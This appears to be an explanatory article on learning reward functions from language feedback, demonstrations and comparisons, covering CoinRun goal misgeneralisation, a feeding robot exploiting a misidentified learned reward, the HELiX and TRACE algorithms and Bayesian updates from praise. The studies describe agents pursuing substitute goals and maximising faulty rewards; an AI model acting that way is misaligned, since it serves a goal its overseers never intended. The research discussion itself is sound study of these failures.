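# Learning rewards and causal structure from natural-language feedback and explanations

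## What it means to learn from feedback and explanations

Learning from natural-language feedback is an area of machine learning in which people use words to train an artificial agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The words may be praise, an instruction, a preference or an explanation of why something went wrong. Most other training methods rely on a less informative signal, such as a score after each attempt, a recorded demonstration or a choice between two attempts. Language appeals to researchers partly because far more people can talk than can write a scoring rule. It also lets a teacher say which aspect of an attempt mattered. Researchers do not yet know whether such teaching improves behaviour in situations unlike those in training, or only in familiar ones.

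### A robot that needs charging

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a household cleaning robot to introduce the problem. The robot's makers can program it to use a power socket, but they cannot know whether a particular owner wants it to charge in the living room or the kitchen. The robot has to learn that from the owner.

Three terms cover most of what follows. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions: with a low battery in the hall, turn left. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. A *feature* is a property of an action or situation on which the reward may depend, such as being in the kitchen or having a person in the room. Sumers and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

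R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a),

where s is the situation, a the action, φ a list of ones and zeros for the features that are present or absent, and w a list of weights. The weights are the owner's preferences. An owner who wants the kitchen clear has a negative weight on "in the kitchen", and that weight stays the same when the furniture moves, although the robot's route has to change.

### Rewards from demonstrations and comparisons

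Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the behaviour of a competent agent. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the learner assumes that an expert follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so good paths are much more likely than bad ones, but the expert can still make mistakes. The learner works out the best behaviour under its current guess at the reward, counts how often that behaviour leads to each situation and action, and compares those counts with the expert's. It raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the guess predicts and lowers it where the expert goes less often.

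Comparisons ask less of the teacher, who needs only to recognise the better of two attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the usual loop in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The agent acts and trains on its current estimate of the reward, a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and a neural network adjusts the estimate to fit the person's choices. All three processes run at once. The link between rewards and choices is commonly the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers clip B to clip A is

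exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

with r the total reward in each clip. If B is worth one point more than A, the person picks B about 73% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both clips changes nothing.

### Many goals that fit the same data

That last property is a small example of a general problem, which is that many reward functions can fit the same data. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh give an extreme example. A reward function that assigns the same number to every action makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity demonstrations and comparisons leave even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity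 is harmless. If the goal is only a good policy, the learned reward function needs to have the same best policies as the true one, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change those. The ambiguity is harmful when two reward functions agree on everything in the data but differ elsewhere.

When *confounded features*, which always occur together in training, affect the reward, different weights can fit the same feedback. Suppose that on every training evening the family cooks in the kitchen while the living room stands empty. "In the kitchen" and "someone else in the room" are then always both 1 or both 0. If the owner gives the robot −2 for charging in the kitchen and 0 for the living room, the learner can conclude only that the two weights add up to −2. Weights of −2 and 0 fit perfectly, as do 0 and −2, and more evenings of the same kind would not show which pair is right. On the first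 evening that the family sits in the living room and leaves the kitchen empty, the robot would charge in the living room if it had learned the first pair and in the kitchen if it had learned the second.

The owner could settle it by saying, "The kitchen is fine when nobody's cooking." Language might supply the missing information in this way, but sentences are ambiguous too. Sumers and colleagues take the remark "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" as evidence against situations where robot and owner are both in the kitchen, but the learner still can't tell whether the owner would mind its company in the living room.

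### The CoinRun agent

The best-known case of an agent learning the wrong one of two confounded goals comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, against a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which suggests that it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall".

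Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function in CoinRun was correct throughout, but it never penalised running right because running right always led to the coin during training.

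Raw success rates can hide the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%. When the coin is in the middle of a level, a player who ignores it will often run into it anyway. The follow-up suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The failure is easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But a designer has to know that position is the confounded feature before varying it.

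Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method without that requirement in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They first proved why rare counterexamples may not help. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separates the true goal from the substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. If training stops anywhere within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent. They propose an adversary that keeps choosing the levels with the largest *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable score, which are the levels where the substitute goal fails. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimising the worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise within the space of levels it could have trained on. In practice, current methods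 of this type did better than standard training but still failed sometimes. They also assume that someone can build situations that separate the two goals and supply a reliable reward in them. Neither can be taken for granted for a robot in a private house, where a sentence of feedback or explanation may be far easier to provide.

When training includes no cases that distinguish between possible goals, the agent's built-in biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents in their mazes tended to favour shape over colour. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairings of objects and also found that goals from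 an early stage of training persisted after a later stage with a different goal. Preferences in the unfamiliar pairings were mostly consistent, and a single score per object predicted the favoured one in about 90% of held-out pairs. But because the two studies got opposite results on colour and shape, it is hard to predict with confidence which feature a new agent will favour.

### Held-out cases and out-of-distribution tests

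A generator can produce endless new CoinRun levels. A new level with the coin at the right is a *held-out* case, meaning that the agent has never seen it but it comes from the same source as the training levels. A level with the coin in the middle belongs to an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses situations that differ systematically from those in training. The agent did well on the held-out levels and badly on the out-of-distribution ones. A good score on held-out cases therefore doesn't show which of the confounded features the agent relies on, because those features stay confounded in every new sample from the same source.

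Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated comparisons from a known reward function, trained a network on 52,326 of them, and then trained simulated robots to maximise the learned reward. In a task where a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, the learned reward picked the better attempt in 97.6% of held-out comparisons, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a second task, scratching an itch, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate, but the robot trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward.

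In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, so "distance from the mouth" and "how far in front of the mouth" rose and fell together. The network learned to use the second, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient. Few if any of the recorded attempts went behind the head, so the data gave the network little reason to score that region lower, and the robot went there in maximising its reward. The learned reward was 277 points for the faulty behaviour and 124 for the correct behaviour, so the search for a high reward had worked, but the reward itself was wrong.

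The preferences in this experiment came from a formula and the features were physical measurements, so the experiment contains no human misjudgement. The problem could be worse with real teachers, and Tien and colleagues found that noisy preferences aggravated it.

### Kinds of teaching language

Teachers put different things into words. The owner of the charging robot might use any of these:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
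|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | praise or criticism of what the agent did | "Well done tonight." |
| Instruction | language that names an action to take, or one that the agent should have taken | "You should have gone to the living room." |
| Description | language about which features are good or bad, without naming an action | "A robot underfoot while people cook is a nuisance." |
| Explanation | language that links a situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task | "You ran flat in the hall because you set off with the battery half full." |
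| Critique | text about what is wrong with an attempt, and possibly how to mend it | "Right room, but you parked across the doorway; stay along the wall." |

Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Sumers and colleagues count explanations as a type of descriptive feedback. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, instead count a description as an explanation if it conveys something relevant to the task. In their example, an agent has just turned on an oven. Saying that this heats the oven for baking is an explanation because it connects the action with a goal. "The oven is silver" is true but explains nothing unless the colour matters to the task.

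A second distinction, separate from the categories in the table, is whether language teaches what is wanted, how the world works, or how to do the task. "I want the hall clear at night" is about the reward function. "The kitchen socket is dead" is a fact about the world, and a robot that mistakes it for a dislike of kitchens will keep avoiding the room after an electrician fixes the socket. "Go round the table, not under it" is about the policy, and it stops being useful once the table is gone.

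Fu and colleagues argue that a description of the goal transfers to new environments better than a description of the actions needed to reach it. "Go to the fruit bowl" can become a reward for having a fruit bowl in view, which works in any house, unlike a fixed sequence of turns. They trained a network to turn commands into rewards for an agent in simulated houses and compared it with one that imitated expert actions directly. On new tasks in familiar houses, the reward learner succeeded 51.9% of the time and the imitator 19.6%. In new houses, the rates were 36.4% and 8.5%.

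The comparison somewhat favors the reward learner, since it could compute a perfect plan from a full model of each new house while the imitator had to act at once. When the agent had to find its own way by trial and error, success in new houses fell to 8.0%. This drop is little evidence of a problem with the language, because a reward fitted directly to the true one reached only 9.2% under the same conditions, where the agent still had to learn how to get what the owner wanted.

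### From coded advice to ordinary speech

Researchers were teaching reinforcement learners with advice before any of these experiments. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let an observer interrupt a learning agent with suggestions written in a simple programming language. Their method inserted each suggestion into the part of the agent that estimates how good an action is, and later experience refined it. Robotics researchers then turned to English commands, at first translating each one into a fixed series of actions that often suited only one situation. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, instead used demonstrations to learn which reward function a command stood for, and their system transferred commands to new environments and to a robot with a different set of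 actions. In 2019, Fu and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and camera-style images, using commands from a fixed grammar ("go to X", "move X to Y"). In 2020, Sumers and colleagues let teachers type whatever they liked and treated their comments as evidence about the reward.

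## How much different kinds of feedback can teach

A designer who wants people to teach an agent in words has to choose what kind of feedback to ask for. Saying "wrong" is quick but tells the agent very little. Pointing to the faulty step tells it more, and supplying the right step tells it more still. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out how large these differences can be.

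### Learning from text when the reward stays hidden

In their model, the agent takes an action, reads a piece of text about it and acts again. Every action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees it. The researchers use the rewards only to measure the agent's total regret over all rounds.

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses. Each describes the task in words or code, with enough detail to determine how good every action is and what feedback it would get. For a film recommender, one hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy films. A *verifier* compares each hypothesis with the feedback and gives it a penalty between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0 means the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far, though it may still be false.

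Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the feedback is "match", that rules out 0 and leaves the other two. If the feedback is "miss", with a comment that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier could count the comment against 0.5, which a bare "miss" would not justify.

### What the guarantees assume

The proof that an agent can learn from text alone rests on three assumptions. One is that the agent can tell from a hypothesis how good each action would be, and that the true hypothesis is among those it considers. Small errors in its reward estimates are tolerable. If the estimates are off by at most δ, the bound on regret grows by 2δ per round, so an error of 0.05 adds 100 points to the bound over 1,000 rounds. Leaving out the true hypothesis is worse. For example, a robot that considers only hypotheses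 about rooms will never work out that its owner objects to the noise of the charger.

The agent also needs a verifier that can interpret the feedback. If the text is random, or the agent cannot interpret it, the verifier cannot use it to rule anything out.

The remaining assumption is that the feedback is unbiased. The true hypothesis must have a penalty at least as low as any other, averaged over the comments that an action might draw. This allows random mistakes. An owner who misspeaks one evening in ten slows the robot's learning but doesn't mislead it in the long run. But if the owner is too polite to complain and says "that's fine" whenever the robot charges in the kitchen, every such remark fits "the owner doesn't mind the kitchen" better than it fits the truth, so more feedback makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' algorithm never readmits a hypothesis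 after rejecting it, so it can't correct the mistake later.

Milder bias also raises the bound on regret. If the true hypothesis's average penalty can exceed the lowest possible one by Δ, the bound gains a term proportional to the number of rounds times the square root of Δ. Up to a constant, then, a bias of 0.01 adds 0.1 per round. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), on a system that matches users with language models, contains a similar result: a unit of informative language lowers the bound on regret by one unit, and a unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. If a teacher misleads by the same amount every round, the total increase can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

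### The transfer eluder dimension

To compare kinds of feedback, Xu and colleagues define the *transfer eluder dimension*, which extends a measure that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which every action could still surprise the agent. More exactly, for a small tolerance ε, an action can still surprise the agent if two hypotheses differ by more than ε on its reward, even though the feedback that one predicts for the earlier actions would add at most ε² in total penalties under the other. When the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine all the rewards. "Transfer" here means going from feedback to reward, not to new situations.

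The main example is a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step, such as a mathematical argument. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits each has the same structure, with L = 5 and S = 10. The figures below are orders of magnitude and omit constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension | For the lock |
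|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The right choice for the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the right steps | constant | 1 |

With pass/fail feedback, a failed attempt rules out only that one combination. If the owner names the first wrong dial instead, the agent can leave the earlier dials alone and turn that one until the owner stops naming it, so it tries at most ten digits on each of five dials. A correction gives the right digit for a dial, so the agent doesn't have to search for it, and the number of attempts doesn't depend on how many digits a dial has. After a demonstration, the agent knows the whole combination.

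Most of the gain comes from adding the position of the first wrong dial, a single number from 1 to 5, which reduces the figure from 100,000 to 50. When each step has only two options, locating the mistakes teaches as much as correcting them. Xu and colleagues show this with a hidden string of zeros and ones. If the feedback marks every digit as right or wrong, the dimension is 1, whereas an agent with pass/fail feedback on a 20-digit string has about a million possibilities to search. They call the position of the first error an "explanation", but it is closer to a critique.

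The advantage extends beyond locks. Xu and colleagues prove that, on this measure, learning from language is never harder than learning from reward, as long as the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that disagree about rewards.

The example so far involves only one lock. A demonstration shows the agent how to open that lock but doesn't help it with the next one, whereas a remark about how the owner picks combinations might help with both. Xu and colleagues extend their model to situations that change from round to round. A hypothesis then has to predict the rewards in all of those situations, so the agent may learn much less from a single demonstrated answer.

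### The HELiX algorithm

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built on this theory, repeats three steps after each piece of feedback:

1. It drops every hypothesis whose average penalty so far is clearly higher than the lowest one.
2. It looks for an action that is best under every surviving hypothesis. If there is one, it takes that action, since further learning could not change the choice.
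3. If there is none, it finds the hypothesis and action that together promise the highest reward, and tries that action. Either the promise holds and the reward is high, or the feedback can help to rule the hypothesis out.

After T rounds, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Its T-dependent factor is 0.32 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. The square root softens the differences between kinds of feedback: other things equal, going from pass/fail to the first wrong dial divides the bound by about 45, although the dimension falls by a factor of 2,000. If the penalty has a more convenient form, such as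 a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T, the usual rate for learning from rewards.

The researchers replaced HELiX's exact calculations with prompts so that it could run on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The model writes three hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and proposes an action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1. If one action has the top score under every hypothesis, HELiX plays it. Otherwise it plays the action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

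The baseline was the same model writing one hypothesis and one action per turn. HELiX and the baseline both played 20-turn games of Battleship and Minesweeper. In Battleship, which used 20 maps, the agent had to sink three ships, and after each shot it learned whether it had hit a ship and which type. The hidden reward gave 0.5 points for a hit that didn't sink the ship. In Minesweeper, it gave 0.2 for a safe square and 1 for solving the board, and subtracted 0.2 for an invalid move. HELiX collected more reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. Xu and colleagues present the rewards as curves, without totals.

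HELiX also used far more computation than the baseline. In Battleship it used 2.81 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) against the baseline's 0.70 million, or 4.02 times as many, and in Minesweeper it used 3.73 times as many. The extra computation may explain part of HELiX's lead, but it can't explain all of it, because a version without the consensus check in step 2 used even more tokens, 4.51 and 4.59 times the baseline, and earned less than the full algorithm.

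The researchers also checked whether the true hypothesis stayed among the model's candidates, as it should if feedback is unbiased. They read through 10 Battleship games by hand and found that it did at 96% of steps. But a program generated the feedback and always reported hits correctly, so the figure is no evidence about feedback from polite owners. The model's hypotheses were also not always sound. In one transcript it works out where a two-cell ship might be, although the game as described has ships of three, four and five cells.

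### Easy problems that score as infinitely hard

A problem can have a high transfer eluder dimension and still be easy. Xu and colleagues give a simple case in which the feedback names the best action, whatever the agent did, but gives no information about how the other actions compare. Those actions could have any rewards, so hypotheses can still differ on those rewards and the dimension is infinite. HELiX nevertheless solves the problem in one step, because the same action is best under every surviving hypothesis. The demonstration in the lock example avoids this difficulty only because a lock has one right combination and every other combination earns 0, so the answer determines all the rewards.

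Random text also has an infinite dimension, so the least useful feedback gets the same score as some of the most useful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can't estimate the dimension for a language model that reads ordinary comments. The measure helps explain why locating an error is so useful in a simplified problem, but it is little help in choosing between two real ways of collecting feedback.

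### Naming the missing requirement

Users rarely identify the steps they dislike by number, but they often name something they wanted, as in "I wanted something from the 90s". *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) models a user's wishes as K requirements from a list of H candidates. If an agent uses a comment only as evidence against its current guess, it has to try candidates blindly, and the number of tests grows with H. If it can also extract a missing requirement from a comment with probability p, the number grows with K/p. For 60 candidates, 3 requirements and p = 0.5, that gives 60 and 6 tests, ignoring constant factors. Those constants are large in the proofs, so for problems this small the experiments are better evidence than the bounds.

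In one experiment, agents had to find a three-colour code in a version of the game Mastermind. As the palette grew from 3 colours to 20, the number of candidates grew from 9 to 60. The success rate of the agent that used only contradictions fell from 100% to 74%, and its average number of tests rose from 9 to 51. The agent that also used the named requirements succeeded at least 99% of the time, and its average number of tests rose from 4 to 18.

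However, the learner has to extract the name from the sentence. In twenty questions, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded in 12% of games when it read the raw comments and in 100% when software first decoded the violated requirement for it. In film recommendation, the figures were 17% and 40%. Larger models might close much of this gap, but ranking feedback by its information content assumes that the learner extracts all of that information.

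Li and colleagues also studied false feedback. When feedback names a requirement, their method, TRACE, shows the user several recommendations that satisfy it and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. In the film task, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, against 23% for the best method that adopted each named requirement at once. The researchers then replaced half of the named requirements with false ones of the same type, such as a wrong decade. TRACE's success rate fell to 60%, and that of immediate adoption fell to 8%. Much of the gap existed before any corruption, but TRACE also lost a smaller share of its successes, one third against about two thirds.

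The protection depends on reliable contradictions, and this experiment did not make them less reliable. When a language model, rather than fixed rules, judged the contradictions, a version of TRACE that doesn't use names fell from 57% to 21% on a more lenient measure of success. Testing would not help much with the polite owner, because that owner never contradicts anything.

### When telling beats showing

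A demonstration is the most informative feedback for a lock because there is only one answer to learn. When the lesson is a rule, people may learn more from words. In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had participants play an online game in pairs. The learner steered a figure around the screen for eight seconds, collecting objects worth +1 or −1 without knowing which were which. The teacher could see the values but couldn't steer. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the level as a demonstration.

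The objects varied in colour, shape and filling, which made eight kinds. The rule for which objects were good could be simple, such as "blue", or combine features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, the researchers asked the learner for the value of each kind. Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who had read messages knew the rule better than learners who had watched demonstrations. Both groups did worse on more complex rules, but the demonstration group's results fell further.

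The learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that only triangles count, much as the CoinRun agent learned to move right.

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why words had worked better. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. Teachers who typed messages then described positions instead, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Their learners learned much less of the more complex rule, and even with simple rules they scored lower than learners who watched demonstrations. The demonstrations hardly changed, because in 75% of them the teacher played for the highest possible score, which requires no knowledge of the features.

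So the advantage of language came from naming the features in the rule. A remark about pink shapes still applies on the next level, unlike a remark about the top left corner. But the game never introduced a new kind of object, so the experiments measured how well learners picked up a rule, not how far they could extend it.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulations where artificial agents developed their own teaching signals. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher was less competent.

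### What each kind costs the teacher

The transfer eluder dimension counts a one-word verdict the same as a full demonstration, even though they take a teacher very different amounts of effort. To give a pass/fail verdict, a person only has to recognise success, but in the lock example they may have to give tens of thousands of verdicts. To locate the first error, the teacher has to check the steps in order and recognise a wrong one. To correct it, they also have to know the right step.

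A learner who starts with every digit of the lock wrong gets the same five digits from five corrections as from one demonstration. If only one digit is wrong, the learner needs one correction, while a demonstration still goes through all five. This may be part of why training language models on critiques is appealing, since their first attempts often need only small repairs.

Teaching by demonstration is harder for the learner than for the teacher. When Sumers and colleagues asked participants how difficult the game was, teachers who demonstrated rules of moderate complexity found it easy, but their learners found it hard. When teachers sent messages instead, both sides found the game easy if the teacher could see the features and hard if not.

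A teacher who uses words also has to guess what the learner doesn't know. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately wrote about the most valuable objects, the pink circles, but mentioned only later or never that triangles were worthless.

Guarding against false feedback takes more of the user's time. With one test per requirement, TRACE reached 65% success after an average of 4.4 replies from the user. With five tests, it reached 73% with a limit of 20 recommendations and 86% with a limit of 60. An instruction or a description may take only a sentence, but which is more useful depends on how many decisions the agent will make before the teacher speaks again.

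## Turning comments into a reward function

A comment is most useful if it keeps guiding the agent after the teacher stops commenting. One way to do this is to treat the comment as evidence about the reward weights, which stay the same when the situation changes. Sumers and colleagues, who came up with the charging robot, built a procedure that does this for any comment the teacher types. Newer systems follow much the same steps but use language models for most of them.

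### From a message to a score and a target

Before any learning takes place, the procedure reduces each message to a number for how positive it is and a list of the features it concerns:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks and handles each piece separately, since teachers often put praise and advice in the same message.
2. VADER, an existing program for judging the tone of social media posts, gives each piece a *sentiment* score from −1 to 1, which the procedure multiplies by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16.
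3. A simple classifier decides whether the piece is evaluative feedback, an instruction or a description. The researchers trained it on 685 remarks that they had labelled by hand.
4. The procedure looks up the relevant features, using a different rule for each kind of remark.

| Kind | Example | Features the score applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | "Not a good move" | those of everything the learner just did |
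| Instruction | "Top left would have been better" | those of the actions named, whether or not the learner took them |
| Description | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | those mentioned |

The procedure turns the list of features into a vector f and scales it so that its entries add up to 1. Praise for an attempt with many features therefore counts as much as a remark about a single feature.

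### Updating the weights

Sumers and colleagues assume that the sentiment score ζ is the weighted sum of the target features plus random noise:

ζ = f · w + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

The learner has to work backwards from ζ and f to the weights w. It keeps a Gaussian belief about them, which consists of a mean μ (its best guess at each weight) and a covariance matrix Σ (how unsure it is about each weight, and how errors in different weights go together). The standard formulas for Bayesian linear regression update both after each remark:

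μ′ = μ + Σf (ζ − f · μ) / (f · Σf + σ²)

Σ′ = Σ − (Σf)(Σf)ᵀ / (f · Σf + σ²)

The term ζ − f · μ is the difference between the teacher's score and the score the learner expected. If it is zero, the learner's best guess doesn't change, but its uncertainty shrinks.

The researchers start every weight at 0 with a variance of 25, so the learner is about 95% sure that each weight lies between −10 and 10. They set the noise variance to 0.5. Suppose the learner picks up a pink square and a pink triangle, and the teacher responds with praise that scores +10. The target f is (0.5, 0.5) and the expected score is 0. Σf is then (12.5, 12.5) and the denominator is 13, so each weight rises by 12.5 × 10 / 13, or about 9.6.

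The teacher now adds a description, "Pink squares are great", which scores +15 and has the target (1, 0). The weight for pink squares rises to about 14.8, and the weight for pink triangles drops to about 4.8, although the teacher said nothing about triangles.

The estimate for triangles drops because the praise showed only that the two weights average about 10. Weights of 15 and 5 fit the praise as well as 10 and 10. After the praise, each weight has a variance of 13.0 and the covariance between them is −12.0, so if one is higher than the learner's guess, the other is probably lower. Once the description shows that squares are worth more than 9.6, triangles must have contributed less to the praise. The new weights average 9.8, so they still fit the praise. Without the earlier praise, the description would have left the estimate for triangles at 0.

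The example also shows that praise can do little to separate the weights of confounded features. Praise leaves the variance of the *difference* between the two weights at 50, while the description reduces it to 3.6.

The learner trusts the tone of a remark too much. Its noise variance of 0.5 implies a typical error of only about 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30. If a polite owner says "that's lovely" but means "please stop", the learner will take the compliment almost at face value.

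### Three artificial learners and their teachers

To collect real teaching language, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game much like the later one in *Show or tell?* (2023), with typed messages after each of ten levels. There were five objects in each corner of the screen, each worth between −10 and 10. An object's colour showed whether its value was positive or negative and its shape showed how large the value was, but only the teacher in each pair knew what the colours and shapes meant.

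Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of these rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Some rounds contained more than one kind. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved. The researchers suggest that instructions were rare because it is harder to specify the best set of objects than to say what makes an object good.

They then recruited another 148 people to teach one of three artificial learners. The *literal* learner used the procedure above. The *pragmatic* learner added two rules of thumb about how people talk. If a remark had no clear tone, such as "pink circles", it used a score of +15. After every remark, it also made a second update with a score of −30 for all the features the teacher had not mentioned, since teachers were assumed to mention what matters. A full speaker model would derive such habits from a theory of how people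 choose their words. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly from the teacher's words and the learner's moves.

| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

The scores are percentages of the highest possible score. For the last column, the researchers drew descriptions from many different teachers and tested the learners on 100 other levels.

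The pragmatic learner did nearly as well as the human learners, who had a slight advantage because they saw their score after each level, which revealed part of the reward function. The artificial learners had only the teacher's words and their own moves to learn from. The rules of thumb helped most with descriptions, probably because people often name a good feature without saying that it is good.

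All three did better with a live teacher than with messages replayed from the human games, and the advantage grew over the ten levels. A live teacher can respond to the learner's own mistakes.

Without any hand-written rules, the network did about as well as the literal learner, but it failed on negative descriptions, such as "yellow is bad". Teachers had rarely used them, so the network had few examples. This would be a serious problem for a household robot, because warnings are often phrased this way.

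The new levels came from the same generator and used the same colours and shapes, so none of this tested the learners out of distribution. The literal and pragmatic learners also depended on hand-written lists of words for each colour and corner, so using either in another setting, such as a kitchen, would require writing new lists.

### Comments that compare

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the word lists with a learned link between comments and movements. A person watches a robot arm and says how it could improve, for instance "move farther from the stove". One neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a language model does the same for each comment. Each training example is a pair of movements, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. Training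 adjusts both networks until the embedding of the sentence points in the same direction as the embedding of B minus that of A.

The system can then add the comment's embedding to the embedding of the movement the person watched. The sum represents an imaginary movement, improved in the way the person asked. To learn the reward function, the system applies the Bradley–Terry model as if the person had seen both movements and chosen the imaginary one. It also assumes the person would prefer this movement to those that other comments would have produced, since the person chose to mention the stove when they could have mentioned speed.

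A reward function combines all the comments. Yang and colleagues also tried using each comment only to pick the next movement, without learning a reward. In simulation, the robot improved but never reached the best movement, because it didn't retain earlier comments and could cycle through the same movements.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comments and, separately, made 20 choices between pairs of movements. On average, they rated the comment method 23.9% higher. Comments also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, because people had only one movement to watch. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. Slightly more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for comments).

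This was a small study, and its design made it unlikely to expose a bad reward function. The robot picked its final movement from 32 recordings, so it could not search for strange behaviour that happened to score well. The system could also interpret comments only about objects in its training data.

### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. *Text2Reward* (2023) gives the model an instruction and a compact description of the robot's surroundings, and the model returns code that computes a reward at every moment. A person can watch the trained robot and comment, and the model revises the code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, robots trained on this code learned about as fast and succeeded about as often as robots trained on expert-written code. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses as baselines both Text2Reward and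 Eureka, a related system that uses test results to improve its programs over many rounds.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. A designer supplies the features and the model chooses only their weights, so the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for Sumers and colleagues. Given a goal such as "drive as fast as possible without going off track", the model proposes weights, an agent trains on them, and the model adjusts them after reading a summary of the agent's performance. This process runs for five rounds.

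A model that writes reward code from an instruction doesn't fit the reward to recorded clips, so coincidences in the clips cannot mislead it. People can also read the code and object to it. But the code can still leave out something that nobody thought to mention, and the omission may not show up in performance statistics from the training environment. In CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for running right would have had excellent statistics until someone moved the coin.

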